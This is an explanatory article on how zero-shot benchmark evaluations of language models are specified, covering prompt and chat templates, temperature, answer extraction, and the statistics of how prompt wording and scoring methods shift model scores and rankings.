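# Zero-shot evaluation protocols for large models

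## What a zero-shot evaluation protocol specifies

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads a passage as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many also accept images. Researchers test a model with a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks with reference answers, and report the share it gets right. Each question or task, together with its reference answer, is called an item.

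A zero-shot evaluation gives the model instructions and test items but no solved examples. The protocol specifies the text surrounding each question, how the software picks tokens, the maximum output length, and how to find and mark the answer in the output. A score depends on both the model and these rules. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) says that the factors affecting a benchmark score include the exact model version, the prompt format, the sampling settings, the scoring procedure and the route of access. To compare models, evaluators commonly hold a few of these constant by giving every model the same prompt, setting the sampling temperature to zero and scoring all the answers by one rule.

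### From the benchmark file to the score

In this invented example of a typical school-science benchmark item, the question is "Which gas do green plants take in for photosynthesis?", the options are oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium, and the reference answer is B. The benchmark file stores the item as a single record, with one field for the question, a list of options and a field for the correct letter. The harness is the software that processes this record and produces a score.

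The harness first inserts the record into a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps. The basic template in *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of how option order affects answers, begins with "Answer the following multiple-choice question", followed by the question and the lettered options, and ends with "Respond with only the letter."

The prompt may then be wrapped a second time, in a chat template that readers of a paper rarely see. The template adds markers that show where the user's message starts and where the assistant's reply should begin. Developers train conversational models on text with these markers, and each model family has its own template. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sending the same user message to two model families, each through its official chat template, so the two families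 received different complete strings. Base models, which have had no conversational training, often have no chat template. The experiments in *When are likely answers right?* (2026) therefore use bare text for base models and the chat template for the others, while the main experiments in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) omit the template for every model because some had none.

The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text. This loop stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches its output budget, the largest number of tokens it may produce. A compliant reply to the photosynthesis question is the single token "B".

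Protocols differ widely in how many tokens they let a model generate. *EgoExo-Next* (2026), a benchmark whose answer options are images, allows 32 for models accessed through an API. Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From knowledge to judgment*, allowed 100 for questions from the Chinese nursing licence examination, and *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about formal diagrams of processes, allows up to 128,000. A low limit can ruin a run if the model's reasoning counts towards it. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, capped multiple-choice replies at 300 tokens, and one reasoning model returned 11,826 empty replies out of 19,536.

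The model replies in text and the reference answer is a letter, so a letter has to be extracted from the reply. Usually a short program does this by searching for a pattern, such as a capital letter after the words "Final answer:". (Some harnesses skip generation and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the four options.) If the extracted letter matches the reference, the item earns 1. The protocol also needs a rule for replies in which the program finds no letter. *Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026), a benchmark on Philippine heritage sites, counts a reply without a valid answer as wrong, while *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) drops replies that its program cannot parse.

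Last comes the average. If the benchmark has N items, the harness reads answer âᵢ for item i, and the reference answer is aᵢ, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 when the two letters agree and 0 otherwise. Blind guessing among four options earns 0.25 on average.

### Examples and reasoning

The "shots" in zero-shot are solved examples, meaning questions with their answers. A few-shot prompt places some of these before the question being scored, so the model can copy the format and perhaps learn something about the task. Few-shot prompts can contain many examples; *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) reports some with 100, 200 or 300.

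The term "zero-shot" only rules out solved examples, so it is a less complete description than it sounds. *PetriBench* gives the model no solved examples, earlier conversation, outside tools or feedback from other questions, but it does provide a system prompt, a general instruction placed before the user's message, with all the definitions and rules the task requires. An evaluation whose system prompt contained only the word "Answer" would also be zero-shot.

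A protocol also specifies whether the model should reason in writing. Direct prompting asks only for the answer, while step-by-step (chain-of-thought) prompting asks for the reasoning first. The step-by-step template in *A, B, C, or Stable?* keeps the question and options unchanged but asks the model to "briefly reason step by step" and then give its choice on a new line after "Final answer:". *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that take images, uses only direct prompts, to separate the model's capacity from the help that a reasoning prompt supplies. De Leon and colleagues ask for one sentence of reasoning before the answer.

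Labels such as "zero-shot" and "chain-of-thought" need checking against the actual prompt. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven models with zero-shot, chain-of-thought and few-shot chain-of-thought prompts, but on one of their four benchmarks the chain-of-thought prompts still included an instruction to give only the answer. Many recent models also reason before they reply, regardless of the prompt template, unless the evaluator can switch that off.

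### Temperature

Temperature enters when the software picks a token. The model gives each token i a score zᵢ, which can be any number, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature. Suppose that after the photosynthesis question only three tokens have scores worth considering: 2 for "B", 1 for "C" and 0 for "A". Dividing by T before taking the exponential gives these probabilities:

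| Temperature | "B" (score 2) | "C" (score 1) | "A" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | under 0.000001% |

Temperature changes the relative probabilities of the tokens but not their order. The ratio between two probabilities is e^((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), so "B" is 2.7 times as likely as "C" at temperature 1, 7.4 times at 0.5 and about 22,000 times at 0.1. As T approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit and the top token's probability approaches 1.

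At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula divides by zero. Software therefore skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. Manik and Wang specify this in their settings by listing "temperature 0.0" with "do_sample=false", which turns off random sampling. In principle, the same request should then always return the same output, though in practice it sometimes does not.

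Not every API lets evaluators change the temperature. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) prescribes temperature zero "when possible" and the model's default where the API does not allow a change. *PetriBench* instead left the Claude and GPT models at their default of 1.0 because comparable low settings were not available from every provider.

### Bias and variance

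Temperature zero removes one kind of error from a score and leaves others alone, so it helps to separate them. Let θ be the quantity the evaluator is after, say the share of items on which the model settles on the right option, and let S be the score from one run. The bias is the average of S over many runs minus θ. The variance is the average squared distance of S from its own average. Together they make up the expected squared error:

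$$E[(S-\theta)^2] = (E[S]-\theta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(S)$$

Repeating a run and averaging reduces the variance but does nothing about the bias.

The research group Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, has a clear example of bias. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, when guessing would have earned 25%. The cause was formatting. A reply without the line "Answer:" and a letter got no points, whatever the model had chosen, and another 16 runs would have led to much the same figure. (An evaluator who wants to know whether a model follows format instructions might not call this bias at all, since θ would then be a different quantity.)

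Bias can also inflate scores. Manik and Wang found that in their prepared copy of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the correct answer was in position A for all 500 items they had selected. A program that always printed "A" would have scored 100% before they shuffled the options and 23.8% afterward.

Variance in a benchmark score has at least two sources. One is the random sampling of tokens, which greedy decoding is meant to remove. The other is the choice of items, because a benchmark is a sample of the questions someone might have asked. If a model's true accuracy on such questions is p, the standard error from sampling N of them is √(p(1−p)/N). GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so at an accuracy of 77% the standard error is about 3 percentage points, even with greedy decoding.

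### One benchmark, four protocols

The name of a benchmark fixes the questions and the reference answers. It doesn't fix the rest, even for something as simple as GPQA-Diamond, where the harness only has to print a question with four options and read back a letter. In a newsletter post on why scores are hard to compare, Epoch AI listed how four public code libraries set it up:

| Library | Text around the question | System message | Default temperature |
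|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Opens by asking for the correct answer; ends with "Let's think step by step:" | None | 0.0 for models reached through an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Asks for a last line of the form "Answer: LETTER" and for step-by-step thinking first | Varies: "You are a helpful assistant." for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, longer texts for some other models, none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
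| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Starts with the question itself; then asks for the final answer as one of the four letters | None | 1.0 from the command line |
| Groq's openbench | Asks for a last line of the form "Answer: LETTER"; no request for step-by-step thinking | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The first library also has templates for other set-ups, so even naming the library doesn't identify which template was used. Two of the four come from the same company and differ in all three columns. The pieces also depend on one another. A program that searches for "Answer: B" suits the second and fourth templates, but it could easily miss a correct reply to the first, which doesn't specify a format for the final answer.

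How much evaluation settings matter depends on the model. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant with so few questions, and it also appeared when the set-up stayed the same. Settings seem to have mattered more for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that it scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55% ± 3 points over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because those who publish scores often do not report their prompt and temperature.

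### What a short protocol statement leaves out

Most papers describe their protocol in a few lines. The core of De Leon and colleagues' description is typical: "All models were evaluated in a zero-shot setting", and "Inference was performed with temperature set to 0." They give more detail than many authors do, reporting that they switched off optional reasoning modes, asked every model for one sentence of reasoning and an answer in a fixed format, and capped replies at 1,024 tokens.

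A reader repeating the experiment from the paper alone would still have to guess many of the details. De Leon and colleagues do not print the prompt or mention a system message. They do not explain how they ordered the options in most tasks, what pattern their program searched for, or how many times they ran each model. They do not name the services that ran the open-weight Qwen and Llama models, though the choice of service can affect a score. Their released code may supply some of these details.

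Zhan and colleagues give a fuller statement in only two paragraphs, one on the prompt and one on the settings. They report the complete Chinese template, the temperature, the 100-token cap, the absence of a system prompt, and a top-p of 1.0. Top-p can exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, but at 1.0 it excludes none. They also asked the models a tenth of the questions twice and got consistent responses 99.7% of the time.

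Evaluating a model on images involves protocol choices that a text benchmark does not have. In one of the *Tanawpamana* tasks, the model reads the name of a heritage site and picks its photograph from four. De Leon and colleagues report that the photographs were at most 1,024 pixels on the longer side. They do not report whether the model received four separate images or one image containing all four, or how the prompt matched each answer letter to its photograph.

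## Why evaluators give every model the same prompt

If one developer runs GPQA-Diamond through OpenAI's simple-evals and a rival runs it through Groq's openbench, their models receive different instructions, so the gap between their scores reflects differences in both the models and the prompts. The usual remedy is to retest all the models with one prompt template. Evaluators who do this argue that it stops anyone from choosing a prompt to raise a preferred model's score, makes the runs easier to repeat and keeps costs down. Many also make the statistical claim that any gap remaining when the wording is held constant must come from the models, but this requires an extra assumption that they rarely state.

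### Flattering prompts, repeat runs and cost

The worry about flattering prompts is older than any current model. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Fathom*, objected to leaderboards whose makers had copied scores out of different papers. Those papers differed in their prompts, in the number of solved examples and in how they read the answers, and most developers did not disclose their prompts at all. Anyone could report the setting that suited their model best, perhaps without meaning to. Zheng and colleagues instead ran more than ten models on over 20 benchmarks themselves, with one setting per benchmark and a few marked exceptions. (Most of their prompts included at least one solved example, so this was not a zero-shot study.)

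*One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulates selective prompting on a leaderboard that lets contributors choose a prompt for their own model. The leaderboard ranks embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks. In the simulation, one model got its best prompts, and its rivals got either their worst prompts or the default ones. Ranks changed even when the rivals kept the defaults, so a contributor can distort the leaderboard by tuning only their own prompt, even without meaning to disadvantage anyone.

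The expected gain from this kind of selection has a simple formula. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, considers a developer who tries K configurations and reports only the best result. On average, the reported score is too high by

$$E[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_K)]\cdot\sigma$$

where the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the score across configurations. For ten attempts the expected maximum is 1.54. If changing the prompt moves a score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer gains about 3 points without improving the model.

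A shared template also makes a run easier to repeat and extend. Evaluators have only one text to publish, and they can test a new model later and add it to the existing table. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) built a leaderboard for the speed, memory use and energy use of model-written code. They wanted to rank new models against old ones without repeating the study, so they gave 13 models the same prompt template and compared only programs written for the same problem in the same programming language and run with the same workload on the same test machine.

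Giving every model the same prompt is also less expensive. Zheng and colleagues say that evaluators would ideally test every model on every benchmark under every possible setting, but that limited time and resources rule this out. Testing ten models on 20 benchmarks takes 200 runs with one prompt and 1,000 with five. Tuning a prompt for each model costs money and also leaves fewer questions for the reported results. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluation bodies, suggests as a starting point that evaluators use 70–80% of the items for tuning and report results only on the rest. For GPQA-Diamond, that would leave at most 59 of the 198 questions.

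Some evaluators acknowledge what they give up by using the same prompt for every model. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) tested six models zero-shot on multiple-choice questions about social bias. They used one protocol "rather than optimizing each model individually", and set the temperature to 1.0 for all six, although earlier work had recommended 1.3 for medium and large models. They write that their results describe how the models behave under common conditions, not how they might behave with individually tailored prompts or settings. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) also avoids tailored prompts "for the sake of comparison", though it gives conversational models a direct question and base models a statement to complete.

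### What a shared prompt cancels

*TriEval* (2026), a test of bias, toxicity and truthfulness, puts the statistical claim plainly. Because all the models received one template, it argues, any contrast between their answers "can be attributed to the models themselves" and not to the phrasing. The reason it gives is that even slight differences in wording can visibly change a model's output. Written out in full, the argument runs:

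1. Changing the wording of a prompt changes a model's score.
2. A given wording raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount.
3. Therefore, if all models get the same wording, the remaining gap between them belongs to the models.

*TriEval* argues that evaluators should give every model the same prompt because small changes in wording can move a model's score. That conclusion follows only if a change in wording moves every model's score by the same amount, an assumption *TriEval* doesn't state. Its premise that wording affects scores doesn't support this assumption, and it would be a little surprising if the effect were exactly the same for differently trained models.

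Splitting the score into parts shows what depends on the second premise. Let Y be the score of model m with prompt p:

$$Y_{mp} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + \gamma_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mp}$$

Here μ is the grand mean, the average over all the models and prompts. The model effect α is a model's average over the prompts minus the grand mean, and the prompt effect β is a prompt's average over the models minus the grand mean. The interaction γ is the part of a prompt's effect that is specific to one model, and ε is noise, for instance from the choice of items. Messing adds terms for items and temperature.

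Now subtract the score of model B from the score of model A when both receive prompt p:

$$Y_{Ap} - Y_{Bp} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ap} - \gamma_{Bp}) + (\varepsilon_{Ap} - \varepsilon_{Bp})$$

The grand mean and the prompt effect appear in both scores, so they cancel in the difference. If the models had received different prompts p and q, the difference would also have contained β_p − β_q, and a model could have scored higher because its prompt was easier. The shared template prevents this. The interaction γ does not cancel, because each model has its own. The second premise is equivalent to assuming that γ is zero for every model and prompt.

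Two invented examples show the difference. Model A scores 70 with the first prompt and 60 with the second. The table pairs it with two versions of model B, ignoring noise:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B, if it responds to wording as A does | 65 | 55 | 60 |
| Model B, if it responds differently | 65 | 66 | 65.5 |

In the first case, both models score 10 points lower with the second prompt than with the first. A leads by 5 points with either prompt, so an evaluator needs only one of them to compare the models. But if the evaluator gave prompt 2 to A and prompt 1 to B, B would appear to lead by 5.

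In the second case, A leads by 5 points with prompt 1 and trails by 6 with prompt 2. The model effects differ by only half a point, in B's favour. Nearly all of the gap under either prompt comes from the interaction, which shifts it 5.5 points towards A with prompt 1 and 5.5 points towards B with prompt 2. Each comparison gave both models the same prompt, so an evaluator who ran only one of them would see nothing wrong.

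Zheng and colleagues found that changing the prompt template reversed the ranking of two OpenAI models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Both templates included one solved example, but one put "Answer:" before the answer, while the other marked the question and answer with "Q:" and "A:". With the first template, code-davinci-002 scored 82.9 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 scored 77.8. With the second, code-davinci-002 scored 82.6 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 scored 83.2.

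The second premise is easier to defend in a weaker form, which requires the interaction to be small relative to the gap the evaluator wants to interpret, rather than zero. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, changing the prompt moved the typical model's overall score by about 14% of the distance between the best and worst models. That shift leaves the distance largely intact but is enough to reorder models in the middle, where scores are close together. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) reports that none of its four prompts was best for every model.

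### Fixing a prompt and averaging over prompts

Evaluators can deal with variation in the prompt by fixing one wording or by averaging scores over many wordings. The two methods are easy to confuse because both produce a single stable number, but fixing the prompt only hides the variation. Every rerun with the same prompt contains the same interaction between model and wording, so agreement between reruns doesn't show how the models would compare with another wording.

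More questions don't help either. Suppose an evaluator draws V prompts at random from all the reasonable ways of wording the task, and tests two models on the same N items with each prompt. Leaving out smaller terms, the variance of the average gap is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{2\sigma_\gamma^2}{V} + \frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N}$$

where σ_γ is the standard deviation of the interaction and σ_ε that of the noise on a single item. A larger benchmark shrinks only the second term. If σ_γ is 2 points and the evaluator uses one prompt, the gap has a margin of about ±5.5 points at the 95% level even with infinitely many questions. With ten prompts the margin falls to about ±1.8. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks on which a language model acts as the judge, where particular judges may favour particular systems: "Items buy nothing" against that,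 and only more judges reduce it.

Error bars that ignore this get worse as the data grow. Messing tested them on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' replies, with language models standing in for the voters. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time, and that rested on one judge model and one prompt, contained it only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. The intervals had narrowed around the average for one particular configuration. (Judges contributed to this as well as prompts, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of wording.)

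An evaluator also cannot estimate σ_γ from a single prompt, because one prompt gives only one measurement of the gap between two models and so cannot show how much that gap varies. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) computes the gap for each of 100 prompt variants, then tests whether the average gap is distinguishable from zero given how much the gap varies from prompt to prompt.

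*MYOPIA* (2026), a study of models that classify images, offers a rare look at both approaches on the same data. It tried ten paraphrases of a zero-shot instruction for recognising German traffic signs and reported one of them in its main table. That prompt turned out to lie at the favourable end of the range for all three models:

| | Reported prompt | Average over the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 71.1% | 59.7% |
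| Second model | 37.1% | 16.6% |
| Third model | 47.1% | 35.8% |

The first and third models gained almost equally from the favourable wording, so the gap between them is 24 points both with the reported prompt and on average across prompts. For this pair, the shared prompt worked as its defenders say it should. The second model gained about 20 points, nearly twice as much as the others, so it trails the third model by 10 points with the reported prompt but by 19 on average. Readers of the main table could not tell which of the two gaps to trust. *MYOPIA* recommends treating any single zero-shot score as one sample from the range of scores that different prompts would produce.

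Whether any of this counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Messing treats prompts as a random sample in order to generalise to other prompts that someone might have written. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise distinguishes between measuring how a model does on one fixed benchmark and estimating how it would do on the larger population of similar questions. A company that has already settled on a prompt for its product and only needs to choose a model should test with that prompt, because the interaction between model and prompt is part of what it wants to measure.

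### Three meanings of "fair"

Boufaied and colleagues use one protocol for all models "to ensure a fair comparison". *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) instead gives each model family its own template, citing "fair and consistent evaluation". It asks Qwen models for step-by-step reasoning and a Llama model for internal thought followed by a short explanation. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because "fair" can mean that nobody cherry-picked, that others can repeat the run, or that the comparison is unbiased, and a protocol can meet one of these standards but fail another.

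A shared template prevents an evaluator from giving two models different prompts, but the evaluator can still cherry-pick the template after seeing the results. In the second invented example, someone who prefers B can choose prompt 2 and truthfully report that both models got identical instructions. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the template before testing any of the models.

The exceptions in *GPT-Fathom* show how easily differences in prompts can still distort a comparison. With the "Q:" and "A:" template, Meta's Llama 2-70B scored only 55.5 on TriviaQA, below the 61.5 of the original GPT-3. Zheng and colleagues therefore listed its score with the other template, 74.0, and disclosed the optimised prompt with a star. This was sensible, since 55.5 almost certainly understates what Llama 2-70B knew. But they listed the older LLaMA-65B at 73.4, its score with the "Q:" and "A:" template.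 The newer model leads by 0.6 points in their main table only because the prompts differ. The older model scored higher with each template, by 73.4 to 55.5 with "Q:" and "A:" and by 75.4 to 74.0 with the other.

Repeating an evaluation depends on having the exact text of its prompts. An evaluator could use a different template for each of five models, and others could rerun all five if they were published. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* prints its templates only in simplified form, which makes the work harder to repeat than the differences between the templates do. A repeatable result may still be wrong, as Yi-34B-Chat's below-chance score on GPQA-Diamond was.

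Lack of bias is the hardest of the three to establish. A single prompt drawn at random gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of the gap between two models averaged over all reasonable prompts, but evaluators seldom draw prompts at random. Someone who writes a template while testing it on model A will tend to keep the wording that works for A, which favours A in a comparison with model B. Shared formatting rules can have a similar effect. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) required five models to answer in plain text and encouraged them to be brief. The paper notes that this makes the answers easier to compare, but lists it as a possible source of bias because it may affect how different models express themselves.

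For this reason, NAAIMES separates how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them. Scoring criteria should always be the same for every model. How far to standardise prompts depends on the goal of the evaluation, because evaluators who use a prompt that works badly on a model learn little about what the model could do with a better one.

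## How much prompt wording changes scores and rankings

Experiments are needed to tell whether the effect of wording varies so little between models that the variation can be ignored. Estimates of how much wording can change a score range from a point or two to more than 70 points. Much of that disagreement comes from how each study grades the answers, and some comes from what the study counts as a change of wording.

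Most of these studies report a spread, which is a model's highest score minus its lowest across the prompts tested. The spread grows with the number of prompts even if the model is no more sensitive to wording. If scores were normally distributed across prompts, ten prompts would give an average spread of 3.1 standard deviations and sixty would give 4.6.

### Formatting in the few-shot prompts of 2023

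The largest and best-known figures are now out of date. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the capitalization of words like "Answer", the punctuation and spacing after them, and the numbering style of the options. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Their main experiments included one or five solved examples in every prompt, so they were not zero-shot. With ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, but the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

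Formatting also changed which model came out ahead. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the lead by at least as much. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. A format that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model only 56–61% of the time, when a coin toss would give 50%. In terms of the score decomposition, little of a format's effect was common to all models. (Formats with nearly equal scores pull that figure towards 50% by chance, so it probably exaggerates the interaction somewhat.)

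The spread also depended on how answers were scored. By default, Sclar and colleagues took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability. When they instead required the model's output to begin with the expected answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Many of the additional failures were outputs that matched none of the valid options.

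In one example, the better format depended on the marking method. The task was to classify stereotypes in short passages, and the two formats differed only in whether a colon followed the words "passage" and "answer". With option probabilities, the format without colons scored 83% and the one with colons 4%. With text matching, they scored 33% and 61% respectively.

### Twelve models under 26 configurations

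*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, August 2026) is a much larger zero-shot study. Parupudi gave 12 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families the same 3,679 four-option items from ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), MMLU (academic subjects) and TruthfulQA. Every model answered every item under 26 harness configurations, always with greedy decoding. Twenty-four configurations combined four prompt templates with six orders of the options, and a program read the answer from the model's text. The other two used likelihood scoring, in which the harness chooses the option that the model rates most probable. Parupudi calls the resulting record of right and wrong answers a "fragility grid".

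One model, gemma4-31b, scored anywhere from 31% to 89% on the same items. The steadiest, mixtral-8x7b, still had a spread of 18.5 points. The top of the ranking changed too:

| Configurations | End of the prompt | Top model | Its score | Its lead, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options labelled "A." | "Answer with the letter only:" | gemma4-31b in all six | 87.3–88.6% | 158–206 |
| Options labelled "(A)" | "The correct option is" | gemma4-31b in all six | 81.5–82.5% | 187–240 |
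| Options labelled "1." | "Answer (1-4):" | qwen3-14b in all six | 60.1–62.8% | 91–292 |
| Options labelled "A)", with a longer instruction | "Your choice:" | gemma4-31b in four, qwen3-14b in two | 74.2–75.4% | 7–27 |
| Likelihood scoring | "Answer:" | llama3.3-70b in one, mixtral-8x7b in the other | 61.0% and 60.5% | 1 and 3 |

Four of the 12 models therefore came first at least once. Two of them led only under likelihood scoring, one by a single item and the other by three. An evaluator who reads answers from generated text would find only two leaders, and which one came first would depend largely on the choice between letters and digits.

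Shuffling the options changed many individual answers but barely changed the top models' scores, since changes in opposite directions can nearly cancel out in the average. Even gemma4-31b, which scored 88% in the original order, answered only 80% of the items correctly in all six orders. For llama3.2-3b, the weakest model, the figures were 55% and 29%.

The effect of switching from letters to digits is hard to interpret because the two templates also differ in their last lines. Parupudi describes them as a matched pair that differs in its labels. However, the letter template includes an instruction to give "the letter only", while the digit template has no instruction to give only a digit. Output was limited to eight tokens, so a model that began with a few words of explanation could hit the limit before answering, and the harness counted any reply without a readable digit as wrong.

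Every model scored lower with the digit template. The best score with it was 63%, against 89% with plain letters, and in three of the six digit-labelled runs gemma4-31b must have scored below 55%. Numbering the options seems unlikely to have made the models know so many fewer answers. Some of the loss may come from replies that the program could not read. Parupudi's released records count these for each item, but the paper does not separate them from wrong answers and leaves that to future work. The grid shows that a reasonable-looking change to the harness can change which model ranks first, but not that the models chose different answers.

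The two likelihood configurations account for much of the remaining variation and produced the lowest score in the grid, 28%. On average, models answered 60% of the items correctly under all six option orders and 40% under all four templates, but only 31% under both the reference template and the two likelihood configurations. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters more than option order or template. However, this comparison changes the task as well as the scoring method, because the likelihood prompts leave out the list of options. A model has to answer a question such as "Which of the following is a mammal?" without seeing the options.

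### Do unstable items manufacture the ranking?

Parupudi goes further and concludes from the grid that the order of neighbouring models on the leaderboard is "manufactured". Parupudi calls an item stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. On the items that are stable for both models in a pair, the two scores differ by at most one item in all 11 neighbouring pairs. Unstable items account for an average of 95.7% of the gap between neighbours, so the order seems to depend on answers that change with the harness.

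The trouble is that hardly any items pass this test. Each pair has only 72 to 336 items that are stable for both models, or 2–9% of the total. Suppose a model has the same probability q of answering an item correctly under each of 26 independent configurations. The item is then stable with probability

$$q^{26} + (1-q)^{26}$$

If a model had a 95% chance of answering each item correctly under each of 26 independent configurations, it would be right under all 26 on only about 26% of items (0.95^26 ≈ 0.26), and the other 74% would be unstable. Real configurations are not independent, which makes more items stable, but a single bad configuration can cancel that gain. A model that scores 31% under one configuration can be right under all 26 on at most 31% of items, however well it does under the other 25.

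The definition also makes a tie on stable items likely, because these items separate two neighbouring models only when one is right under all 26 configurations and the other is wrong under all 26. If model A answered each item correctly under exactly 25 of the 26 configurations and model B under exactly one, A would lead by 92 points on average. No item would be stable for either model, so the whole gap would come from unstable items.

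Parupudi's results include a milder example of this. Mixtral-8x7b scored 8 points higher than llama3.2-3b in the reference configuration, and no configuration in the grid reversed their order. The order is still "manufactured" by the paper's definition, because the two models tie on the 230 stable items they share.

When neighbouring models were less than 1.5 points apart under the reference configuration, the lower one overtook the higher one under 10 to 21 of the 26 configurations. When they were more than 2 points apart, it did so under 0 to 12. A typical configuration reversed the reference order of about 29% of the 66 model pairs. These counts depend on the mix of configurations, and an evaluator who would never use digit labels or likelihood scoring can ignore eight of the 26. Parupudi claims only that the stable items do not determine the order of neighbouring models, not that the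 models are equally capable.

Shorter benchmarks have the same problem. To save money, some evaluators keep only the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. In the grid, the 100 items that did this best were unstable for an average of 96% of models, compared with 85% for all items. Ranking the models on those 100 items produced an average of 5.7 different leaders across the configurations, up from four with all items. Ranking them on 100 random items produced 5.1, so most of the increase came from using fewer items.

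### Marking answers by their meaning

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from errors in marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, using greedy decoding, and marked the answers by both a conventional method and an alternative. The conventional method for the three multiple-choice benchmarks was likelihood scoring. In the alternative, the model wrote a reply, and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it matched the reference answer.

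The difference was very large for some models. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% with likelihood scoring, depending on the template, and the standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge it was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17, or 17 points, for the judged scores. That must be a slip, since 12 scores covering such a range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.)

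The templates may explain why likelihood scoring did so badly. One specifies the reply format "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows it should give a high probability to "I" as its first word. Comparing the probabilities of the answer options at that point may show little about which one the model would go on to choose.

Hua and colleagues also found the improvement when they repeated the comparison on two older models, so newer models do not explain it. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 3.9 to 1.0 for an early Mistral model. This does not directly overturn the 2023 results on Llama 2, which came from few-shot prompts and different tasks, but it suggests that marking probably contributed to them.

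For rankings, the paper uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It averages this over all pairs of templates. The most prominent comparison sets four open models under likelihood scoring against all seven models under the judge, because likelihood scoring was not available for the three proprietary ones. The paper also gives the judged figure for the same four:

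| Benchmark | Four open models, likelihood scoring | Same four, judge | All seven, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Adding models can raise the correlation without making any comparison more reliable. For K models whose ranks differ by d between two templates, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

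If two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring models, their Spearman correlation is 0.2 below perfect agreement when there are four models but only 0.036 below when there are seven. The added models may also be easy to rank. On ARC-Challenge, the three proprietary models averaged 94–96% and the four open ones 83–90%, so templates that ranked the open models differently would still place the proprietary ones first.

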